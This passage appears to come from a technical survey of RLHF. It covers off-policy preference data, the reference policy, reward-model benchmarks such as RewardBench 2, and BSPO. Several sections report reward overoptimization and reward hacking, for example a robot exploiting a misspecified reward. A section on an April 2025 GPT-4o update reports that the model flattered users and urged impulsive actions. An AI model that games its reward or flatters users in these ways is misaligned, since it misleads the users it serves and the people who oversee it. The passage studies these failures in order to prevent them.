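Xu and colleagues tried to measure the cost of a mismatch with SafeRLHF, a public set of comparisons labelled for helpfulness and safety. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, an unrelated set of instructions and responses, and used this model as the reference. They then fine-tuned it further on SafeRLHF's safe responses, a variant of the remedy that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, and repeated the training. Automatic evaluators scored the results, with helpfulness measured relative to the model that SafeRLHF's developers released:

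| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO on new responses, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on new responses, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

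Xu and colleagues say the rise from 55.4% to 71.8% came from a smaller gap between the reference and the data. That may be part of the explanation, but fine-tuning on safe responses also teaches safety directly, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Removing the pairs in which both responses were unsafe added another nine points without changing the reference.

In the rounds with new responses, the current model generated the pairs, a learned reward model labelled them, and the latest policy became the next reference. Safety reached PPO's level, but helpfulness stayed well below PPO's. This procedure changes the source of the responses, the labels and the reference together, so the results show that the combination works for safety, but not which part matters.

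The same paper reports a more extreme failure on CodeContest, a set of programming competition problems. A model trained with DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs solved none of the test problems. The starting model had solved 15.2%, and PPO raised that to 22.4%. Mismatch is unlikely to be the whole cause, because a model trained with DPO on the starting model's own programs solved only 3.2%, even though test cases supplied nearly perfect labels. Xu and colleagues had also worked to find good settings for PPO, so the comparison may favour it.

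### Reweighting the pairs

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) keeps the off-policy pairs but changes how much each one counts. Its method, weighted preference optimization, multiplies a pair's DPO loss by a weight for each of the two responses, and a response's weight is high when the current policy would be likely to write it. Zhou and colleagues average over tokens so that long responses don't get tiny weights, and divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point. If a response's tokens are typically half as likely as sampled ones, its weight is 0.5, and a pair of such responses counts a quarter as much as a typical pair from the policy itself.

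Zhou and colleagues trained on 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs of responses written by other models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Over five runs, WPO, their method of reweighting the pairs, raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 20.6% to 24.4% with a Mistral 7B model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Changing the data helped far more: plain DPO reached 37.9% and 44.2% when they combined five responses from the starting model with one from GPT-4-turbo for each prompt. The new data also had new labels, so not all of this gain came from a closer match between the data and the model. They acknowledge that reweighting doesn't fully close the gap between training on other models' responses and training on the model's own.

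The other WPO results weaken the case for always using on-policy data. Llama 3 did better when trained on its own responses than on those of other models, but Mistral did slightly worse, which the paper attributes to the poor quality of Mistral's responses. Weighting each pair by only its rejected response worked about as well as full WPO, whereas weighting by only the preferred response was usually worse than DPO. On-policy data seems most useful for showing the policy which of its own likely responses to avoid, while good responses can come from elsewhere.

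WPO's weights do not turn off-policy data into on-policy data, because a correct weight divides the policy's probability of a response by the probability that the model that wrote it gave it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which applies that ratio to a separate reward model, notes that WPO omits the denominator. The omission is harmless only if the writing model was equally likely to produce every response. For example, if the policy had written all the data, the correct weights would all be 1, but weighting by probability alone would count its most common responses too heavily. WPO still improved on DPO in that paper's experiments too. Neither kind of weight can add comparisons that are missing from the data.

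### When other models write better responses

A data mismatch can be worth accepting if the other models are better. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, compared four training methods, including DPO, in six data settings. The policy started either from an existing model or from that model after fine-tuning on the preferred responses. For each start, they used one of three sources of training responses:

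- the dataset's own responses, written by other models
- the best and worst of six responses from the starting model, as ranked by a reward model
- two random responses from the starting model, ranked by the same reward model

They trained 225 models per method. On Magpie-Air, whose responses come from a stronger model than the ones they trained, most methods did best with the dataset's own responses. On UltraFeedback, whose responses are worse than the starting models' own, most did best with responses from the starting model.

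The same experiments show that fitting the reference to the preferred responses before preference training can make the model worse. The starting Llama model had a length-corrected win rate of 18.1% on AlpacaEval 2. Fine-tuning on Magpie-Air's preferred responses raised this to 23.0%, while fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's lowered it to 9.8%. Fine-tuning a Mistral model on UltraFeedback's preferred responses lowered its win rate from 27.2% to 13.4%. The fitted reference is closer to the data, but when the data are weak, the policy starts from a worse model and the loss measures the policy's distance from that model.

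Even when the starting model writes all the responses, the choice between random and best-and-worst pairs affects the match. Random pairs give μ = π_ref, but best-and-worst pairs overrepresent the extremes, so a response of median quality appears in them at only 3/16 of its rate under the reference. A response's probability under the reference is therefore at most 16/3 times its probability under μ, and the term that the penalty omits can be as large as 1.67 nats. This mismatch is small compared with the one produced by using an unrelated model's responses.

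The best source of responses also depended on β. When Matrenok and colleagues trained the Llama model on Magpie-Air with their own method, QRPO, the starting model's responses did better at β = 0.1, but the stronger model's responses gave the best result overall, at β = 0.003. This fits the earlier case in which feedback was broader than the reference. A strong penalty keeps the policy from reaching good responses that the reference rarely writes. They warn that the weak penalty suits narrow benchmarks and would probably be unstable in large training pipelines.

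QRPO also removes part of the ambiguity in the A and B example. It replaces a response's reward with its quantile q, the share of the reference's responses that score no higher. For a continuous reward, these quantiles are uniformly distributed under the reference, so Z(x) has a known value, β(e^(1/β) − 1), and the loss can set a target for each response separately:

log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = q/β − log Z(x)

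At β = 0.1, the policy should produce a top-ranked response about 10 times as often as the reference does, and a median one about 0.07 times as often. A policy that kept the right odds between A and B but moved 90% of its probability to C would miss these targets. A policy that met them would leave the correct total probability for responses outside the data, but the loss would not determine how the policy divides that probability among them.

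### Pairs on which the reference favours the rejected response

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training–inference mismatch in DPO. The loss compares the policy with the reference, but the deployed model generates text from its own probabilities alone. This problem is different from training on other models' responses, because it can occur even when the reference wrote every response in the data.

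For each pair, the margin of the policy or the reference is its value of log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). Suppose the reference's margin is −3, so it gives the rejected response about 20 times the probability of the preferred one, and training has moved the policy's margin to −1. The policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability, but its margin is now 2 higher than the reference's. At β = 1, the factor that scales the training step has therefore fallen to 0.12, whereas it would be 0.73 if the loss left out the reference. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction.

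On UltraFeedback, they found that the reference's margin was negative for about 45% of pairs when the reference was a Llama-3-8B model already trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference. Less well-trained references had negative margins more often. This figure doesn't measure how far the reference is from the models that wrote the responses. A reference that had written both responses in every pair would still have a negative margin for about half of the pairs if its probabilities were unrelated to people's preferences.

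Their fix replaces the reference's margin with zero whenever it is negative. They call the method Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO, but it is unrelated to Song and colleagues' HyPO and uses no online samples. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across general chat benchmarks.

Clipping departs from the KL-regularised objective, under which the best margin is the reference's margin plus the reward gap divided by β. In the example with β = 1, if labellers prefer the better response 88% of the time, the reward gap is 2 and the best margin is −1. The training signal weakens there because the policy has reached the trade-off set by the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the best margin for the same preference would be 17, and the reference's −3 would hardly matter. Clipping therefore makes the most difference where the penalty is strong or the reference's margins are large, and there it lets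 the policy move somewhat further from the reference to rank more pairs correctly.

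## RewardBench 2 and the responses on which reward models are tested

Teams that train a separate reward model usually test it before reinforcement learning begins, either on held-back comparisons (ν = μ) or on a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses with known winners. Held-back comparisons include the reference policy's responses only if the feedback data does, and benchmark responses generally come from other models. Neither test includes responses from the policy that reinforcement learning will produce, because that policy doesn't exist yet.

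The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), pairs each prompt with one better and one worse response. Within months, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF training. Researchers still rely on fixed sets of responses. For example, *RM-OPD* (2026), which proposes a way to train reward models that generate text, tests them on eight public benchmark suites.

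### Whose responses RewardBench 2 contains

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties (questions with several right answers). About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. In every domain except ties, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good response among four, so guessing gives 25%. In ties, the size of the scores matters as well as their order, because the model also earns credit if the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The best reward model scored 84.1, and leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench.

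Twenty models wrote most of the responses, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The pool includes deliberately unsafe models for the safety set, because most recent models correctly refuse harmful requests. Some models were also prompted to produce flawed responses. Part of the factuality set comes from a system prompt asking for subtle errors, and the rejected responses in the focus set answer a slightly altered question. Malik and colleagues found that reward models caught induced factual errors more easily than natural ones, but kept the induced errors because natural ones alone would have made the set too small.

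The paper's training experiments use Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, as both the starting point and the reference. The response pool includes responses from the finished Tulu 3 8B model but not from this earlier version. The test results therefore apply to the reference's responses only to the extent that related models write similarly.

The choice of models that write a test's responses also affects which reward model scores highest. On 977 prompts answered by eight models, reward models tended to rank responses from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models did. Malik and colleagues therefore wanted a varied pool of models, so that no family had an advantage. This variety also makes the test's responses less like those of any single policy.

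### A good guide to best-of-16, a poor one to PPO

Malik and colleagues first checked whether RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results. Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. Benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the selected answers at 0.87.

Best-of-16 is an undemanding use of a reward model. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 1.8 nats, and it can't multiply any response's probability by more than 16. The coverage coefficient with respect to the reference is therefore at most 4, whatever scores the reward model assigns. Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak generator because stronger models got so many answers right that choosing among those answers revealed little.

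The results with PPO were different. RewardBench 2 trained the same starting model against 17 reward models, with β at 0.05, and averaged its scores over nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tests, so its numbers are comparable only with each other.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with feedback on the PPO prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
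| Three poor ones built on Tulu | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with feedback only on other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark identified the bad reward models. Among the nine in the first row, a higher score made no visible difference to the PPO result, and of all the decent reward models, the three with the highest scores helped the policy least. Without the three poor reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72. That figure depends heavily on which reward models the team chose to train with, so it isn't an estimate for reward models in general. RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of the PPE benchmark gave the same misleading ranking.

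One comparison in these results isolates the effect of the reward model's starting network. Malik and colleagues trained three reward models on the Tulu preference data with the same learning rate and number of passes, one starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The Llama-based model scored 69.4 on the benchmark, and the policy trained against it reached 56.4. The Tulu-based models scored about 60, and their policies reached 59.5 and 60.3. The feedback, the test, the reference and β were the same, so no mismatch between μ, ν and π_ref can explain the gap. The Llama-based model was slightly better at choosing among 16 of the reference's own responses. It did worse only under PPO, which can move the policy much further from the reference. The gap remained when the team repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker penalty.

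Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They advise teams to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. But their experiment covers a narrow case, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in later training. The team left out reward models with a different tokenizer, such as those built on Qwen, because PPO is harder to set up with them. The two reward models trained on feedback only for other prompts also fell short, but the responses in their training data differed as well as the prompts.

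### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the link between accuracy and policy quality more systematically. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reversed a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they trained one policy on the imperfect reward and another on the gold reward with identical settings, then computed

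(gain in gold score from the imperfect reward) / (gain in gold score from the gold reward)

Accuracy on the original RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO without a KL penalty. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that generate text and scored about equally on three benchmarks. A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained with one as the judge, but when it was trained with the other, its results on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed even though its reward rose steadily.

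Testing on the reference's own responses (ν = π_ref), an obvious remedy, did not make accuracy a better predictor in an experiment by Wen and colleagues. They replaced the RewardBench responses with new ones from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their starting policy. The rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 under PPO, which is within the margin of error, and fell from 0.75 to 0.64 under best-of-n.

The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the preferred responses in the test came from the top ranks and the rejected ones from the middle. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because PPO pushes the policy towards highly ranked responses, so errors there matter most. Accuracy predicted PPO results less well as they rewrote more of the test prompts. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation under PPO only from 0.64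 to 0.67.

### Why one reward model suits one policy and fails another

Accuracy ignores how far apart a reward model's scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over a policy's own responses to a prompt:

V = E_π[(r(x,y) − E_π[r(x,y)])²]

The variance V of the reward model's scores across a policy's responses to a prompt equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent responses. If V is small, the reward model barely distinguishes the responses that the policy is likely to write, and the training signal is weak. Razin and colleagues prove that the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is averaged over the training prompts under the starting policy. This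 bound holds even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

The same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another. Suppose it scores one excellent response at 1 and everything else at 0. For a policy that writes that response 20% of the time, the variance is 0.16. For a policy that writes it once in 10,000 times, the variance is 0.0001, and the minimum training time is about 12 times longer if the other terms in the bound are equal. A reward model that rewards a different excellent response could work well for the second policy but not for the first. Razin and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that no single reward model is best for every starting policy.

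The formula for the optimal policy supports the same conclusion. When the scores of the reference's responses vary by much less than β, the optimal policy is about V/(2β²) nats from the reference and raises the average score by about V/β, where V is the variance of those scores. A small KL divergence may therefore mean only that the reward model gave the reference's responses similar scores, which is not evidence that the scores are correct.

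Their first experiment also shows how much the choice of test responses can matter. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B as the starting policy and used a strong reward model as the true reward. They then trained five reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, replacing other models' responses with the starting policy's own for a varying share of the prompts:

| Share of prompts with the reference's own responses | Accuracy on the reference's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses | Reward variance |
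|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

The two tests rank these reward models in almost opposite orders. A team that relied on the test with other models' responses would choose the reward model in the last row, which is the least accurate on the reference policy's responses. Razin and colleagues report that reward models like this one trained the policy poorly and tended to lead to overoptimization.

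Wen and colleagues and Razin and colleagues varied different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Wen and colleagues trained all their reward models on the same responses but with different amounts of label noise, which probably lowers accuracy no matter which model wrote the test responses. Razin and colleagues' reward models learned from different responses. The source of the test responses should matter most when the training responses differ, as they usually do on a public leaderboard, where each team has trained on its own data.

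After one pass over the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94, while accuracy alone had a negative correlation. The experiment had only a few reward models, and one was an artificial case with perfect rankings and compressed scores, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models. Policies trained with more accurate reward models still usually reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy, a benefit that variance lacks.

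In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. Which reward model gave the highest true reward depended on the starting policy. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Policies trained against it also gained the most in the reward they were trained on, but their true reward did not follow the same pattern.

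### Agreement on test data, disagreement after training

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models can differ while scoring about the same on a held-out test. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. This gave 25 reward models of each size that differed only by chance. On held-out Reddit summaries, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so accuracy barely distinguished them.

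The reward models disagreed as soon as anyone optimised against them. When two with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, their choices differed more than half the time. During reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy every 2,000 steps and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, most of all when the KL penalty was weak. The penalty helped, but they point out that it doesn't address the shift away from the reward model's data when that data didn't come from the reference policy, which they say is the general case.

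Disagreement between reward models can therefore serve as a warning without new labels, but agreement is less reassuring. Policies trained on the average score of five reward models with different pretraining seeds usually did better than those trained on one, but they still picked up habits that all five rewarded. For a chat assistant, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of the policy's responses after training. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues think the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses are far from the data.

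### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests can miss a problem even when they use the new policy's responses. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals, and for this one it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

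OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch the model because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI published no KL divergence, penalty strength or reference policy for this update, so the episode is evidence about gaps in validation but not about whether a penalty failed. The evaluations examined the updated model itself, so they didn't lack on-policy responses, but they didn't measure the quality that had gone wrong. The A/B test relied on users' approval, the same kind of judgement that produced the new reward signal. A test whose labels share the reward's bias can't expose that bias, just as new labels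 could not correct the copying that Ziegler and colleagues' labellers had rewarded.

### A test matched to the run

A matched test would use responses that the policy writes during training, with labels from a source independent of the reward. A team could save the policy at, for instance, 0, 2, 5 and 10 nats from the reference and sample responses to the training prompts each time. People would then compare two kinds of pair:

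- Two responses from the same checkpoint show whether the reward model still ranks the policy's responses correctly.
- One response from the checkpoint and one from the reference show whether the policy has really improved.

The first kind alone isn't enough, because a flaw that every response shares cancels out. If all the policy's answers have become lists, comparing them with each other can't reveal that the reward model overrates lists. For the second kind, the Bradley–Terry formula turns each score gap into a predicted win rate. If the checkpoint's predicted win rate is 85% and labellers prefer it only 55% of the time, the reward model is overrating the policy.

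A team that already collects feedback could afford the labelling. With a thousand pairs per checkpoint and an accuracy of about 70%, a five-point fall between two checkpoints would be about 2.4 standard errors. Four checkpoints with a thousand pairs of each kind would take at most 8,000 comparisons, compared with the roughly 64,700 that Stiennon and colleagues collected for training. Some pairs would need two labellers, since accuracy can also fall when the responses become harder to tell apart.

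No fixed public dataset could test every team's reward model on the responses its policy will produce. Each reward model leads the policy to different responses, so response pairs from one team's checkpoints would suit only runs with a similar reward model, starting policy and KL penalty. A benchmark could instead standardise the procedure and have each team collect its own pairs.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) already tests a reward on the policy's own samples. It trains Qwen3-1.7B on questions with known answers, and the reward is a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers compared the reward with the answer key on all 25,600 samples in a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy did not learn to exploit the judge. This is good evidence for that run, but the answer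 key let the researchers label every sample automatically, and most uses of a learned reward lack one. The study also found the problem that Razin and colleagues describe. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong, and the reward gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

For tasks without an answer key, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) scores every training sample with two gold reward models whose scores never enter the reward. This is practical for a whole run, but the gold models may share errors with the reward they check. *EvoRS* (2026) checks during training whether the reward is still higher for the intended behaviour on the policy's responses, and revises the reward system when it finds a fault. Once those checks shape the reward, they are part of the training, so a team would need separately labelled samples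 to find out whether the final policy is better.

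## Behavior-supported policy optimization: a penalty built from the feedback data

A team that knows which responses trained its reward model can use that knowledge during reinforcement learning as well as in testing. Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), introduced by Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, penalises the policy for writing tokens that are very unlikely under the feedback data, even if the reference policy often writes them. It targets the part of KL(π‖μ) that the usual penalty omits.

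### Support and distance in offline reinforcement learning

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past actions and can't try new ones. Researchers call the policy that produced the record the behaviour policy. The learner has to extrapolate to estimate the value of an action missing from the record. Because it then chooses the action with the highest estimate, it tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated. Dai and colleagues cite a 2020 tutorial on offline reinforcement learning by Levine and colleagues and a 2022 method by Wu and colleagues called supported policy optimization.

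A learner can avoid actions missing from the data by staying close to the behaviour policy, or merely by staying within its support. Suppose the behaviour policy took a good action 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. A policy that always takes the good action has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the behaviour policy, so a distance penalty discourages it, even though the data contains plenty of evidence about that action. A support constraint allows this policy and rules out only actions that are missing from the data.

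Offline reinforcement learning also separates the source of the data from the model used as a prior. In the 2019 dialogue experiments by Jaques and colleagues, for example, a reply could be likely under the pretrained reference model yet unlike anything in the recorded conversations used as data.

### How BSPO works

In RLHF, the behaviour policy is the feedback distribution μ, taken one token at a time. Let s be a prompt and the response so far, and let μ(a|s) be the probability that a labelled response continues with token a. Dai and colleagues estimate μ(a|s) with the reward model itself. Trainers usually remove a language model's next-token layer when they turn it into a reward model. Dai and colleagues' version, ScoreLM, keeps that layer beside the scoring layer and minimises

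(Bradley–Terry loss) + α × (average of −log μ(a|s) over the tokens of the labelled responses)

with α set to 0.01. Keeping the second output hardly changed the accuracy of the scores.

In the theory, a token is supported if μ(a|s) is above zero. A language model gives every token some probability, so that rule would exclude nothing. In practice, BSPO requires an estimated probability above 10^(−4). Thresholds of 10^(−5) and 10^(−6) also worked well, while training improved more slowly at 10^(−3) and 10^(−7).

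BSPO applies this test through the critic, a second network that PPO trains to estimate how much reward a partial response will lead to. Let Q(s,a) be the value of adding token a to s. Standard training moves Q(s,a) towards

r(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)]

where s′ is the text with a added, a′ is the policy's next token and γ discounts later rewards. Researchers call this update the Bellman operator. BSPO keeps it for supported tokens and gives every unsupported token Q_min, the lowest value possible. A high score for the finished response therefore can't raise the value of an unsupported token.

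In the experiments, the critic estimated the value of the text after each token, and its target after an unsupported token was a floor of −15. Floors between −10 and −25 gave similar results. PPO raises or lowers a token's probability according to its advantage, an estimate of how much better the response went than the critic expected. With γ = 1, the critic's value just after a token enters that token's advantage with weight 1 − λ, where λ is a standard PPO setting. At λ = 0.95, a common choice, a value of −15 lowers the advantage by 0.75 compared with a value of zero. At λ = 1, the value would have no effect on that token's advantage, so the strength of the penalty depends on both λ and the floor.

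The published algorithm also keeps the KL penalty from the starting policy. BSPO therefore supplements the usual penalty and allows trainers to weaken it.

### What the theorems guarantee

Dai and colleagues prove that applying the modified operator repeatedly converges to a single set of values. Unsupported tokens have the lowest value, so a policy that always picks the highest-valued token uses only supported ones. For such a policy, every supported token keeps the value the standard operator would give it. The constraint therefore doesn't distort the choice among supported tokens, whereas an ensemble or a KL penalty also changes the reward for responses that the feedback covers well. Each update raises the expected reward until the policy is the best of those that use only supported tokens.

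But "best" means the highest score from the reward model. The theorems don't show that the highest-scoring supported response is good, and Dai and colleagues assume a well-trained reward model. The proofs also assume that values are exact and that each update can freely change what the policy writes after any partial response. They leave out the KL penalty, so the final policy in the theory always writes the same response to a given prompt.

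### Agreement with the gold model

The experiments follow the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a gold reward model replaces human raters. Dai and colleagues trained a gold model from Llama3-8B using 57,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They then used it to relabel 30,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on the result. The starting policy was Alpaca-7B, an early open instruction-following model. Other models wrote most or all of the UltraFeedback responses, so μ differs from π_ref.

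To find out whether token support indicates a reliable score, they collected the responses that ordinary PPO produced during training. They paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. Three runs with different random seeds gave these rates of agreement:

| Run | Every token supported | At least one unsupported token |
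|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

The paper's main text reports only the first run, which has the widest gap, 17.8 points. The average gap is 14.3 points, which is still large, and the gap is in the same direction in every run.

Unsupported tokens may not be the only cause, because unsupported responses became more common later in training. By then the proxy probably preferred the policy's response in almost every pair, so the agreement rate would just measure how often the gold model preferred it too. A rate of 58% might only show that a heavily optimised policy had stopped improving on its starting point.

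Length could also contribute, since PPO's responses grew towards the maximum the researchers allowed. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsupported, a 100-token response would have a 10% chance of containing at least one unsupported token, and a 300-token response would have a 26% chance. Comparing responses of equal length from the same stage of training would help separate these explanations.

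The gold model was also trained on UltraFeedback, so a response unlike the proxy's training data is probably unlike the gold model's as well. Some of the disagreements may therefore be the gold model's mistakes.

### Safe at larger KL distances

The gold score rose throughout BSPO training with all three proxies. Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with five alternatives: PPO without a penalty, PPO with a KL penalty, a method that caps the proxy score, and two ways of combining four reward models. Most of these overoptimised, and as they did, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply, whereas it stayed low under BSPO. BSPO also reached the highest gold score with 15% label noise added, and its score kept rising in a repeat on a smaller dataset, AlpacaFarm.

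Dai and colleagues then ran the KL penalty with several coefficients. The gold score rose reliably only close to the starting model, and the KL-penalised policies overoptimised at smaller distances than BSPO reached safely. They conclude that the region within a given distance of the reference doesn't match the region where the reward model is reliable. The earlier example with responses D, E and F also had good responses that were far from the reference but common in the feedback. Gao and colleagues had found that changing the strength of a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given distance. BSPO did change it, which suggests that the direction in which a policy moves matters as well as the distance.

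In a further test, GPT-4o replaced the gold model as judge, and the reward model was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback's original labels. After 158 training steps, BSPO's responses beat the starting model's 61.5% of the time, compared with 46.8% for PPO without a KL penalty and 51.8% for an ensemble that uses its members' lowest score. This is better evidence of real improvement, because the judge wasn't trained on the same data as the gold model. But the test included no policy with a KL penalty, so the only evidence that BSPO is safe at larger distances still comes from the gold model.

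### Supported tokens can form an unfamiliar response

BSPO tests each token separately, but the coverage coefficient depends on the probability of the whole response. A token can pass with a probability just above 1 in 10,000, so a 200-token response can pass with a probability of about 10^(−800). If the policy always writes that response, the ratio of the policy's probability to the feedback probability is about 10^800. The test therefore ensures only that KL(π‖μ) is at most the logarithm of that ratio, about 1,840 nats, and that the coverage coefficient is at most its square root, 10^400. Both limits are far too high to guarantee anything about the reward model's error.

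In the three-response example, response C, with the made-up study, had a probability of 0.0001 in the feedback. If a single token marks the point where C departs from A and B, that token has a probability of 0.0001 and fails the test, so BSPO suppresses C. If C departs through two tokens with a probability of 0.01 each, C is just as rare, but both tokens pass. Only the ordinary KL penalty then restrains C, and C reached 20% of responses under that penalty.

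The test can also reject good text. A correct but unusual surname might easily have a probability below 0.0001.

Errors in the estimate of μ add to these problems. ScoreLM starts as a pretrained language model, and the next-token loss has a weight of only 0.01, so its estimate may partly reflect text in general instead of the labelled responses. Fluent text unlike anything the labellers compared could then pass the test. The smallest proxy, GPT-2-large, also tokenizes text differently from Alpaca-7B, and the paper doesn't explain how the test matches the two tokenizations.

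Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the test can also miss unfamiliar prompts. For example, ordinary code would probably pass even if the feedback contained no coding questions, because a language model can still predict the next token confidently.

### A penalty towards the feedback that failed

An earlier attempt to keep a policy near its reward model's training data made the results worse. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied simulated robots whose reward networks learned from up to 52,326 comparisons of recorded movements. A programmed true reward supplied the labels. The networks ranked 93% to 98% of test pairs correctly, but the policies trained on them often failed:

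| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The reward network learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. The robot then earned more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

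Tien and colleagues tried to prevent such shifts with a classifier trained to distinguish the states and actions in the reward network's data from those of a policy already trained on the learned reward. The classifier's log odds estimate the log ratio between the two distributions, and averaging them over the policy's states and actions estimates a KL divergence. They froze the classifier, subtracted a multiple of its estimate from the reward, and trained a policy on the result. None of the four multiples they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped. They concluded that the policy had learned to exploit the penalty as well as the reward.

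A classifier of this kind is reliable only near the two sets of examples it was trained on. A new policy can move to states found in neither set, where the penalty is an extrapolation. If the classifier wrongly labels such a state as part of the reward network's data, the log ratio is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus.

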